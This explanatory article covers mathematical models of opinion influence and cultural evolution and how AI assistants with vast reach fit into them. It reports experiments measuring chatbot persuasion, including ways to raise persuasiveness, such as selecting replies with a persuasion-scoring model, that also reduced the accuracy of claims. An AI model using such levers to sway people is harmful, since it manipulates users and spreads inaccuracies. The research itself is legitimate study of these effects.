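# How AI systems with vast reach change networks of human influence and the evolution of culture

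## How influence networks and cultural evolution are modelled

An influence network is a map of who affects whose opinions or habits. Social scientists have used mathematical models of these networks since the 1950s to work out when people who talk to one another come to agree and when they keep disagreeing. The theory of cultural evolution tries to explain why some words, techniques and beliefs spread through a population over generations while others disappear. Both fields began by studying how people learn from other people. AI systems that answer questions and write text for the public now take part in these exchanges, and researchers have begun to add them to the models.

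### Nodes, links and weights

An influence network consists of nodes and directed links. A node represents a person or another source of opinions, such as a newspaper. A link connects a listener to a source, but the source may not listen in return, as when a reader follows a columnist who has never heard of them. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1, the share of trust the listener gives to that source. A person's weights, including the weight on their own current opinion, add up to 1, so trusting one source more means trusting another less.

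For a group of n people, the weights form an n-by-n table called the influence matrix T. The entry T_ij is the weight that person i puts on person j. Row i shows whom person i listens to, and column j shows how much direct attention person j receives. Person j's reach is the number of other people who put a positive weight on person j.

The social psychologist John R. P. French published one of the first models of this kind in 1956. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), French mainly wanted to measure social power, a person's ability to steer the group, and agreement was secondary. In his model, people give equal weight to every opinion they can see, including their own. The mathematician Frank Harary later corrected and proved French's conditions for agreement. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot allowed any set of weights. He intended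 his model for panels of experts who need to merge their individual probability estimates into one.

### The DeGroot rule

In the DeGroot model an opinion is a number, for example a probability or a position on a scale from 0 to 100. In every round all members of the group replace their opinions with the weighted average of the opinions they listen to. If p(t) is the list of opinions in round t, the rule is

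p(t+1) = Tp(t).

For a single person i, this means multiplying each source's current opinion by the weight T_ij and adding up the results.

As an example, three people are connected in a line. Persons 1 and 3 each give a weight of 0.5 to their own opinion and 0.5 to person 2's. Person 2 gives a weight of 0.5 to their own opinion and 0.25 to each neighbour's. The rows of T are then (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). If their opinions start at 0, 60 and 100, they change each round as follows.

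| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 55 | 80 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 55 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 48.75 | 55 | 61.25 |
| 4 | 51.9 | 55 | 58.1 |

After the first round, the distance between the outer two people and the middle one halves each time, and everyone's opinion approaches 55. This is higher than the simple average of the starting opinions, 53.3, because person 2, who began at 60, has more influence than the others.

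The influence weight of a member is the share of the group's long-run opinion that comes from that member's starting opinion. The entries of T, by contrast, record only direct trust in a single round. The influence weights are the list of numbers s that adds up to 1 and satisfies s = sT. This means that a person's influence is the sum of the influence of everyone who listens to that person, each multiplied by the trust the listener gives. For person 1 the equation is s₁ = 0.5s₁ + 0.25s₂, so s₁ is half of s₂, and by the same calculation so is s₃. The influence weights are therefore 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the final opinion is 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 100 = 55. Golub and Jackson (2007) point out in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that Google's PageRank system ranks web pages with a related calculation, using links between pages in place of trust between people.

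A person's influence also depends on how much they listen to others. Suppose person 2 becomes more open and gives a third of their weight to each of the three opinions, while the others change nothing. This is French's equal-weight version of the same network. The influence weights become 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the group now settles at about 54.3. Person 2's share of the total influence falls from half to 43 per cent, although the others trust person 2 as much as before. When all links run both ways and everyone splits attention equally among their links, a person's influence is proportional to their number of links. Here those numbers are two, three and two, counting each person's link to themselves.

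### When everyone converges on one opinion

Golub and Jackson give the standard conditions for agreement. The network must be strongly connected, which means that a chain of listening leads from every person to every other. It must also be aperiodic, which means that the lengths of its closed loops have no common divisor greater than 1. Without this second condition, people may never agree. For example, if one person starts at 0 and another at 100, and each adopts the other's opinion and ignores their own, they swap opinions forever. A strongly connected network is aperiodic if at least one person gives some weight to their own opinion.

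Agreement is possible under looser conditions too. A group is closed if its members listen only to one another and a chain of listening connects each member to every other. The whole network converges on one opinion exactly when the network contains a single closed group and that group is aperiodic. People outside the closed group converge on its opinion, and their own starting opinions have no influence weight. If there are two closed groups, each settles on its own opinion. The pattern of links alone determines whether a group converges, while the sizes of the weights determine which opinion it reaches and how fast.

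The smallest closed group is a single person who listens to nobody else. Modellers call such a person a committed agent, a stubborn agent or a zealot. Someone who gives equal trust to their own opinion and to each of two committed agents ends up exactly halfway between the agents' opinions, whatever that person believed at first.

The averaging rule assumes that people count the same information several times if it reaches them by several routes. Golub and Jackson cite laboratory experiments that support this assumption. Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv studied three-person networks and found that participants updated fairly well in some circumstances but had trouble with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin. The rule's fixed weights are harder to defend, since people do stop trusting sources. Golub and Jackson call the model rigid on this point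 and treat it as a first approximation. Another weakness is that averaging never widens the range of opinion in a group. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson noted that a very broad class of models ended in universal agreement, whereas studies of divided communities found two camps.

### Alternatives to plain averaging

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, modelled lasting disagreement by letting the circumstances that formed a person's first opinion continue to affect it in every later round. In the usual form of the model, person i gives a fixed weight g_i to their first opinion and the remaining 1 − g_i to the DeGroot average. If all three people in the example above give half their weight to their first opinions, they settle at about 19, 57.5 and 86 instead of converging on 55. The model reduces to the DeGroot rule when g_i is 0 for everyone, and a person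 with g_i equal to 1 is a committed agent.

In bounded confidence models, people are influenced only by opinions close to their own. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) simulated 625 people with random opinions between 0 and 1, who each repeatedly replaced their opinion with the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of it. With a distance of 0.01, 38 separate opinions survived. A distance of 0.15 left two camps, and one of 0.25 produced consensus. These were single runs, but 50 runs at each of 40 distances showed the same general pattern. The camps form because people at the extremes have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards. They cluster there and draw in others from the sparser areas nearby, until the gap between the camps is too wide for either to influence the other.

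In the voter model, everyone holds one of two opinions, and at each step a randomly chosen person copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour instead of averaging several. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to work from 1973 on spatial conflict. In any finite connected population, chance alone eventually brings everyone to the same opinion. If 30 per cent say yes at the start and anyone can copy anyone, the probability that all end up saying yes is 30 per cent, and the average time to reach agreement grows in proportion to the size of the population. On networks where some people have more links than others, those with many links have more influence on the outcome because they are copied more often.

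Threshold models describe a choice between acting and not acting. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group that must act before he or she joins. If F(x) is the share of people with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) is the share acting at time t, then r(t+1) = F[r(t)]. Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 people. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, only one person riots, even though the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51.

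These rules can be hard to distinguish with a single observation. Starnini and colleagues show that quite different mechanisms can produce the same shift in opinion after one message. In the three-person example, if everyone moves only half as far towards the DeGroot average as before, the first round brings the group to 15, 57.5 and 90. This happens whether people have a lasting attachment to their first opinion or are merely slow to change. The slow group still ends at 55, while the attached group never reaches agreement. An experiment that measures opinions once before and once after a conversation therefore does not reveal the long-run result.

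### Variation, transmission and selection

Cultural evolution is change in how common different cultural variants are. A cultural variant is one of several competing versions of something people can learn from others, such as a word, a recipe, a way of tying a knot or a belief about illness. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, name a 1965 essay by the psychologist Donald T. Campbell as one of the earliest and most influential applications of Darwinian theory to culture. Its title, "Variation and Selective Retention in Sociocultural Systems", summarises much of the idea. People produce new variants by accident, by experiment and by recombining old ones. Other people learn these variants, and some variants spread to more people or stay in use longer than others.

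Culture can evolve without genetic change. In theories of cultural evolution, learning from others is a system of inheritance in its own right. Evolutionary psychology also applies evolutionary ideas to culture, but it treats genetic inheritance as the most important kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains.

The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman applied the mathematics of population genetics to cultural evolution in their 1981 book *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*. They distinguished transmission from parents to children, between members of the same generation, and from older people other than the parents. A cultural variant that passes only from parent to child can spread no faster than families grow, while one that passes between peers can cross a population within a few years, much as an infection does.

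The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson developed a general theory of genetic and cultural inheritance in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Two of the main forces in their theory have no close counterpart in genetics. Guided variation occurs when people improve on what they learned and pass on the improved version. Biased transmission occurs when learners favour a variant because it seems useful, because a prestigious person uses it, or because most people use it.

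A minimal calculation shows how a small bias works. Let p be the share of a population that uses variant A, and let B measure how strongly learners prefer A to its one rival. The share in the next generation is

p′ = p + Bp(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) measures how much variation remains, and change stops when everybody uses the same variant. With B = 0.1 and a starting share of 10 per cent, A reaches 10.9 per cent in the next generation, half the population after about 22 generations and 90 per cent after about 44. Under conformity, by contrast, learners copy the majority more often than its share alone would predict, so a variant grows if it starts at 60 per cent but shrinks if it starts at 40 per cent, whatever its merits.

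In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) contrasts this picture with cultural attraction theory, whose proponents hold that people rarely copy. Instead, people reconstruct what they have seen or heard, and their reconstructions drift towards the same few forms. Jansson adds that variants depend on one another. For example, until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, but most of their cars also had the steering wheel on the left because most came from continental Europe and the United States. This made overtaking dangerous and may have contributed to the switch to driving on the right. A model that gives each variant a fixed advantage leaves out such pressures.

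### Opinion models and culture models

An opinion model tracks each person's position on one question over repeated rounds of conversation. A culture model tracks how common competing variants are over generations, as learners enter the population and older members leave. Positions and variants need different mathematics. Someone who hears estimates of 0 and 100 can settle on 50, but someone who hears "soda" from one friend and "pop" from another does not invent a word halfway between. Averaging removes differences and creates nothing outside the original range, while copying keeps each variant intact until its last user gives it up, and invention adds new ones.

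The boundary between opinion models and culture models is not strict. Golub and Jackson note that the "beliefs" in the DeGroot model can also stand for a behaviour that people adjust to match their neighbours. The voter model fits either field. If its two opinions are two words for the same thing, random copying describes cultural evolution by chance, without selection. Starnini and colleagues nevertheless exclude cultural dynamics from their review of opinion models, which they distinguish as the study of how shared attributes such as values, norms and practices are distributed. An AI system might leave average opinion on a question unchanged and still reduce the number of ways people phrase their answers, a change that only a culture model would show.

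### How an AI system differs from a human node

An AI system can be added to the influence matrix as one more node with its own row and column. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, do this by dividing each person's attention. Person i gives a weight β_i, their AI reliance, to the AI system's output and spreads the remaining 1 − β_i over the usual human sources. At β_i = 0.2, a fifth of each new opinion comes from the AI system and four fifths come from human sources, weighted by the original matrix T.

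An AI system differs most visibly from a human node in its reach. A person has time for only so many conversations, but an AI system can hold very many at once, so almost everyone may have a positive weight in its column. Newspapers and broadcasters also reach large audiences, but they send everyone the same words, while a chatbot writes a separate reply to each user. How far such a source pulls a whole population also depends on AI reliance.

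A widely used AI system also runs as many identical copies, so a second opinion from another copy is less informative than one from an independent adviser. If 100 human advisers each make an independent error of the same typical size, their errors largely cancel, and the variance of their average (the usual measure of its spread) is a hundredth of the variance for one adviser. If 100 copies of one AI system all make the same error, averaging their answers does not reduce it. When the correlation between any two advisers' errors is 0.5, the average of 100 advisers is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. Copies of an AI system do not give identical answers, since the wording of the question and chance both affect the output. Still, a modeller who treats each copy as an independent person will overestimate how much independent information the group has.

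An AI system can learn from the people it advises, as human advisers do, but on the scale of a population, because what its users write can become its training data. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, in each round the system's output moves towards a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs. As well as separate opinions, training data contains patterns in how beliefs and tastes occur together. Jansson attributes part of the success of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to their ability to reproduce these patterns, and describes the models as products of culture that now filter and recombine it.

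AI systems also exchange text with one another, which adds links between AI systems to the matrix. If these systems gave weight only to one another's opinions while people continued to give weight to theirs, the systems would form a closed group as defined above. Under the DeGroot rule, the network's long-run opinion would then depend only on the AI systems' starting positions. If even one of these systems gave positive weight to a person's opinion, that person would regain some influence.

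## What one source that reaches everyone does to opinion

The simplest way to add an AI system to an influence network is to model it as a committed agent that reaches the whole population. Real assistants come close to this because their trained parameters stay the same until the developer changes them. Their answers vary from user to user, but if this variation is unrelated to what users already believe, it averages out across the population. A source that learns from its users is different, because they can also influence it.

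### A fixed position under pure averaging

Let a be the source's position and suppose that everyone has the same AI reliance β. The DeGroot rule becomes

p(t+1) = (1 − β)Tp(t) + βa.

Subtracting a from both sides gives a rule for the gap between each person and the source. Each row of T adds up to 1, so averaging opinions and then subtracting a is the same as averaging the gaps:

p(t+1) − a = (1 − β)T[p(t) − a].

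Averaging can never increase the largest gap between a person's opinion and the source's, and the factor 1 − β then reduces it, so everyone's opinion converges to a for any β above 0. If each person counts in proportion to their influence weight in the human network, the gap between the group's average opinion and the source's is multiplied by exactly 1 − β in every round, whatever the shape of the network. Half of that gap is gone after about 3 rounds at β = 0.2, 14 at β = 0.05, 69 at β = 0.01 and 693 at β = 0.001.

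The three people from the earlier example start at 0, 60 and 100 and settle at 55 if left to themselves. Suppose a source at 100 is added, and each of them gives it a weight of 0.01. After 10 rounds all three are within a tenth of a point of 59.3. After 69 rounds they are at 77.5, and after 230 rounds at 95.5. They first agree with one another and then drift together towards the source. Someone who looked at the group after round 10 would see three people who had reached a compromise by talking, with little sign of the source.

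People who never use the source also move towards it, because they listen to others who do. If only person 1 uses it, with a reliance of 0.04, the gap between the group and the source still halves about every 70 rounds once the three people's opinions are close together. Person 1 has a quarter of the influence in the human network, so their reliance of 0.04 has nearly the same effect as a reliance of 0.01 for everyone.

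In this model, everyone ends up at the AI system's position, a, because it is the only position that never changes. If people also give a weight γ to a newspaper that always takes position b, the group settles at (βa + γb)/(β + γ). With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.04, the AI system accounts for a fifth of the final opinion. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.4, its share is the same, but the group settles sooner.

### When people keep some of their first opinion

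In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a person's first opinion acts much like that newspaper, because it has the same pull in every round. Let λ be a person's susceptibility, the weight left over for everything except the first opinion, so that λ = 1 − g in the earlier notation. With a fixed source the rule is

p(t+1) = λ[(1 − β)Tp(t) + βa] + (1 − λ)p(0).

In the long run the average opinion m no longer changes from one round to the next. If p₀ is the average first opinion, m must satisfy m = λ(1 − β)m + λβa + (1 − λ)p₀, which gives

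m = [λβa + (1 − λ)p₀] / [1 − λ(1 − β)].

Both averages again weight people by their influence, so they are ordinary means if everyone has equal influence. The denominator equals λβ + (1 − λ), which is the source's pull plus the pull of the first opinion. The source's share of the final average is therefore λβ divided by that sum.

| Susceptibility λ | Source's share at β = 0.01 | At β = 0.05 | At β = 0.2 |
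|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure averaging) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 31% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 17% |

With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the source supplies 4.5 per cent of each new opinion and the person's first opinion supplies 10 per cent. The other 85.5 per cent comes from people's current opinions, which in the long run derive from the source and from first opinions. The source's share of the final opinion is therefore 4.5/14.5, or about 31 per cent. With λ = 0.5, the source supplies 2.5 per cent of each new opinion and the first opinion supplies 50 per cent, so the source's final share is about 5 per cent.

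Whether a small, constant influence matters depends on λ. Suppose the average first opinion is 50 points away from the source and β is 0.05. Under pure averaging (λ = 1), the average moves 2.5 points in the first round and 50 points in the long run. With λ = 0.9, it moves 2.25 points in the first round and 15.5 in the long run. With λ = 0.5, it moves 1.25 points in the first round and 2.4 in the long run.

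Repeated measurements would distinguish pure averaging from λ = 0.9, though a single one hardly would. With λ = 0.9, about nine-tenths of the final shift has happened by round 15, and then opinion levels off. Under pure averaging, the group has moved just over half the distance to the source's position by then and keeps moving. If the source stops broadcasting, people under pure averaging stay where they are, while people with λ = 0.9 lose half of the shift in about seven rounds and eventually return to their original average.

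Slowness to change reduces the source's final share when people are also attached to their first opinions, whereas under pure averaging it only delays the outcome. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with separate weights for a person's first opinion and current opinion. If people give a tenth of their weight to their first opinion (λ = 0.9) and half of the rest to their current opinion, and the source gets 5 per cent of what remains, its final share is 18 per cent, compared with 31 per cent when the current opinion has no separate weight. The paper also cites earlier work in which outside media that never adapt pull collective opinion towards their own positions.

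None of these calculations specifies how long a round lasts. It might be a conversation, a day or a news cycle, so 69 rounds could take a few months or decades.

### An AI hub and the wisdom of crowds

A source that moves everyone's opinion does harm if it is wrong, though it may do good if it is right. Golub and Jackson worked out when a network of people who average one another's opinions finds the truth. In their model, each person starts with the true value plus an independent error that is zero on average. They call a growing society wise if everyone's long-run opinion comes arbitrarily close to the truth as it grows. They proved that this happens if and only if the largest influence weight of any one member shrinks towards zero.

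The error in the consensus is the sum of everyone's starting errors, each multiplied by that person's share of the influence. Suppose a typical person is wrong by 20 points. If 10,000 people have equal influence, their errors mostly cancel and the consensus is typically wrong by 0.2 points. If one person has 31 per cent of the influence, that person's error alone contributes 6.2 points, even if another million people join.

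A small group can do the same damage. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if everyone outside it gives some weight to its members, directly or through a chain of other people. If a group of limited size remains prominent as society grows, and the weight each outsider gives it does not shrink to zero, the society is not wise.

An AI hub is prominent by design. Golub and Jackson's own example of a network with a hub shows how much the hub's influence depends on whether it listens. Every ordinary member gives the hub a weight of β, and the hub gives a total weight of δ to the members and keeps the rest for its own current opinion. The hub's influence weight is then

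β / (β + δ).

In this formula, the hub's influence does not depend on the size of the population. If each person gives the hub a weight of 0.01 and the hub gives 0.01 back to the population as a whole, it has half of all the influence. If it gives nothing back (δ = 0), it has all the influence, as the fixed source does. Even a hub that gives all its weight to other people (δ = 1) keeps nearly 5 per cent of the influence when β is 0.05. The condition for wisdom can hold only if the weight people give the hub becomes negligible compared with the weight it gives them. These shares measure the influence of the hub's own starting opinion. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the AI system has no starting opinion, so its influence passes to the people whose beliefs it learns from.

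Golub and Jackson allow one exception, where heavy attention to a few sources need not harm learning because those sources know far more than everyone else. This is hard to achieve under their theorem, which assumes that people's errors cancel, so a large enough crowd is nearly perfect without help. Real populations can also share a misconception, which remains in their average however many people there are. If the average first opinion is wrong by 10 points and a correct source ends with 31 per cent of the weight, the error falls to 6.9 points. If the crowd is right and a source with the same weight is wrong by 10 points, the source introduces an error of 3.1 points.

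### Opinion leaders and easily influenced people

Research on mass media gives reason to doubt that a source with great reach controls opinion. In the 1940s and 1950s, the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld and their colleagues found that people often responded more to one another than to newspapers and radio. They proposed a two-step flow of communication, in which ideas pass from the media to a minority of opinion leaders and from them to everyone else. An opinion leader in this sense is someone whom friends and colleagues consider well informed and ask for advice, rather than a celebrity or an official.

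In an averaging model, a source that reaches other people only through opinion leaders still shifts everyone's opinions, but more slowly. If opinion leaders have half of the influence in a network and only they use the source, then at β = 0.05 the gap between the network's average opinion and the source's position halves in roughly 27 rounds, compared with 14 if everyone uses it. Anyone can consult an AI assistant directly, without going through opinion leaders, but these leaders may still matter because people can check a chatbot's answer with a friend they trust.

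In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) tested whether opinion leaders matter as much as the two-step theory suggests. They simulated populations of 10,000 people choosing between an old option and a new one. Each person followed a threshold rule like Granovetter's, switching once a large enough share of the people they listened to had switched. That share averaged 18 per cent in the main simulations. They made one randomly chosen person switch, recorded how many others followed, and repeated this many times. They classed the tenth of the population with the most direct influence on others as influential.

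Influential people started larger cascades than average people, but in most conditions the difference was modest. In networks where an average person influenced three others, an influential person directly influenced about six, yet their cascades were barely larger than average. Cascade size depended more on whether the network contained enough people, connected to one another, who would switch after a single contact had. If people switch once 18 per cent of those they listen to have switched, these are the people who listen to five others or fewer. Large cascades happened only where there were enough of them, and there almost anyone could start one. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends more on wind and dry wood than on the spark.

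They also looked at much more unequal networks, in which the best-connected person influenced 119 others while the average stayed at three. When these networks were just dense enough for large cascades, the most influential tenth of people started cascades more than ten times the average size. But their cascades were generally smaller than those average people started in the more equal networks, because concentrating influence in a few people left the easily influenced with fewer others to pass the change on to. When the researchers replaced the threshold rule with one that resembles the spread of an infection, influential people still started larger cascades than average, but this advantage was always smaller than their advantage in direct contacts.

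These results do not rule out a large effect of AI assistants. Watts and Dodds excluded media figures, and they knew of no empirical study in which one person directly influenced more than 100 others. Their simulations also begin with a single push, whereas an assistant is present in every round. Starnini and colleagues note that models of such cascades often treat a switch as irreversible, so a brief push can have a permanent effect. A brief push does not have that effect when people average their opinions and can move back.

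The threshold rule can also include an AI source. Suppose a source recommends the new option to everyone and has a weight of 5 per cent in each person's decision. This is below the threshold of 18 per cent, so the source persuades nobody by itself. But a person now needs only 13.7 per cent of their human contacts to switch instead of 18 per cent, so someone who listens to six or seven others becomes willing to follow just one of them. In the version of Granovetter's crowd where only one person riots, all 100 would riot if everyone saw one additional rioter. A weak source that reaches everyone can therefore have its effect by adding to the easily influenced people through whom change spreads in Watts and Dodds's account.

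### How many people AI assistants reach

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company's products had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. CTV News reported in July that OpenAI's user count includes its programming and workplace tools but comes mostly from the chatbot ChatGPT. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports more than 1 billion monthly users for Google's assistant. AI Mode, a conversational form of Google's search engine, had over 1 billion monthly users in July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. These figures cannot be added together to get a total audience, because many people use more than one of the services. A monthly count is also always at least as high as a weekly one for the same product.

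Message counts are scarcer and older. The software vendor Panto cites an OpenAI research paper as reporting that 700 million users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which used a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, reports that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. It also reports that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English.

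Few broadcasters work in so many languages, but audience figures for television and for chatbots measure different things. OpenAI counts anyone who sends one message in a week as active, even if the message is about a recipe. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, written for advertisers, says that people come to ChatGPT "with clear goals". A broadcaster can put one political question before its whole audience in an evening. An assistant usually discusses that question only with the people who bring it up, but unlike a broadcast, it can answer their objections.

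A rough calculation shows that an assistant can reach a huge audience without having a large effect on opinion. Suppose one message in 1,000 concerns a particular public issue. At the 2025 volume this would be 18 million messages a week, but the average user would send one only about every 39 weeks. If users gave each reply a weight of 0.2, their average reliance on the assistant would be about 0.005 a week. Under pure averaging, the gap between users and the assistant would then halve in about two and a half years. If people also gave their first opinion a weight of 10 per cent every week, the assistant would end up with only 4 per cent of the total influence. The share of messages and the weight of 0.2 are illustrative assumptions, and experiments on single conversations can provide better estimates of the weight.

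### Why reach is not influence

A source's reach is the number of people who listen to it, but its influence depends on how much weight they give it, whom they influence in turn, and how much the source listens to others. Golub and Jackson describe a line of people in which the first person is the most influential but has only one direct listener. The first person gives 90 per cent of the weight to their own opinion and 10 per cent to the second person's. Everyone further down gives 90 per cent to the person in front and 10 per cent to the person behind. In a long line, the first person has 89 per cent of the total influence. A hub that reaches everyone has only about 1 per cent of the total influence if each person gives its opinion 1 per cent of the weight and it gives nearly all of its own weight to their opinions.

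Prior beliefs also limit what reach can do. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, simulated the spread of opinions among a billion artificial agents with profiles based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The best-connected fifth of the agents acted as influencers. In one set of simulations, half of the influencers began by agreeing with a statement and half were neutral. The population moved towards agreement when the statement was that short videos reduce attention spans, but towards disagreement when the statement was that the Earth is flat, even though no influencer had started out disagreeing. Over 5,000 rounds, opinions settled into a stable mixture instead of a consensus. The agents' reactions came from language models and from a smaller model trained to imitate them, so the simulation is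 weaker evidence about people than an experiment with human participants.

People may have no prior opinion on a new question to limit a source's influence. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the DeGroot model to networks in which only some members start with information and the others adopt the first opinion that reaches them. An informed member's long-run weight then depends on how much of the network hears from that member first, with well-connected people counting for more. Some networks that pass Golub and Jackson's test fail under these conditions, because the final opinion reflects only a fraction of the available information. By the same reasoning, an AI system that answered questions about a new subject before other informed sources did would gain the weight of everyone it reached first.

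## How much an AI conversation changes a person's mind

How fast and how far an AI system shifts a population's opinions depends partly on β, the weight people give its output. Since 2025, several research teams have measured how much people's stated opinions change after they talk to a chatbot. Their results correspond to a weight of roughly 0.15 to 0.3 for one conversation with a chatbot that argues for a position, but only about 0.002 a week for an everyday assistant that includes an argument when the subject comes up.

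### From a shift in opinion to a link weight

Under the DeGroot rule, one conversation changes a person's opinion from p to (1 − β)p + βa, where a is the AI system's position. The shift is β(a − p), which gives

β = shift / (a − p).

The weight a person gives an AI system is the share of the distance to the system's position that the person moves. Someone who starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, talks to a chatbot that argues for 100 and ends at 60 has given it a weight of 0.2. To exclude changes that would have happened anyway, researchers usually subtract the shift in a control group that chats about something unrelated.

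Experiments measure the shift but rarely the chatbot's position, a. The weights below assume that a chatbot told to argue for a policy has a position at the far end of the scale. If its arguments express only moderate support, say 80, the same 10-point shift implies a weight of 0.33. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the measured share is λβ, which is close to β when λ is close to 1.

For yes-or-no judgements, influence can be measured more directly by how often people switch their answer. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33 per cent of the cases where the system disagreed and in 0.3 per cent of those where it agreed. Few people have firm convictions about such a picture,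 so an AI system's answer may well have less influence on a political opinion.

### Conversations designed to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that collected 76,977 responses from UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

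The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, or 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the statement. These effects imply a weight of 0.19 if the average participant started at 50, and 0.20 if those who disagreed started at 25. The earlier calculation about ChatGPT's audience assumed a weight of 0.2 for every reply, which looks too high. These conversations had about seven exchanges, so a total weight of 0.2 is only about 0.03 per reply.

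Two OpenAI models were more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The difference was 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for its successor, GPT-4.5.

The researchers also tested what makes a chatbot more persuasive. Prompting the model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points from simply asking it to be as persuasive as possible. The team also trained a second model to predict how persuasive each possible reply would be, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. By comparison, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points, and giving the model information about the listener added less than half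 a point on average.

Most of the changes that increased persuasion also increased the number of checkable claims in a conversation and tended to reduce accuracy. The fact-checking system rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62 per cent as accurate when the prompt told the model to supply facts and 78 per cent with other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, a weight of about 0.32. In those conversations 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The errors were probably a by-product of making more claims, because telling one model to use fabricated information reduced its accuracy without making it more persuasive. Still, a network in which the most persuasive sources are also the least accurate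 will do worse than one in which β is unrelated to accuracy.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with several groups of human persuaders, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI system. The weights in the table assume a distance of 50 points.

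| Persuader | Shift in points (0–100 scale) | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 0.09 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 0.17 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 0.19 |
| AI system held to human speed and length | about 10 | 0.19 |
| AI system without limits | about 13 | 0.26 |

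The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' speed and length, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests the higher weight comes mainly from how much the AI system writes. The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so the table does not show how a chatbot compares with a trusted friend.

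### Opinions and actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could get people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The two experiments included 14,779 adults in the UK. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

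The conditions that changed attitudes most were not those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. With so few data points, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation, but other results also suggest that the two effects have separate mechanisms. Presenting facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. Attitudes shifted mostly among people who did not already support the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

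A weight estimated from opinions predicts behaviour poorly. In a threshold model like Granovetter's, an AI system could bring many sympathetic people to the point of acting while average opinion hardly changed.

### How quickly the effect fades

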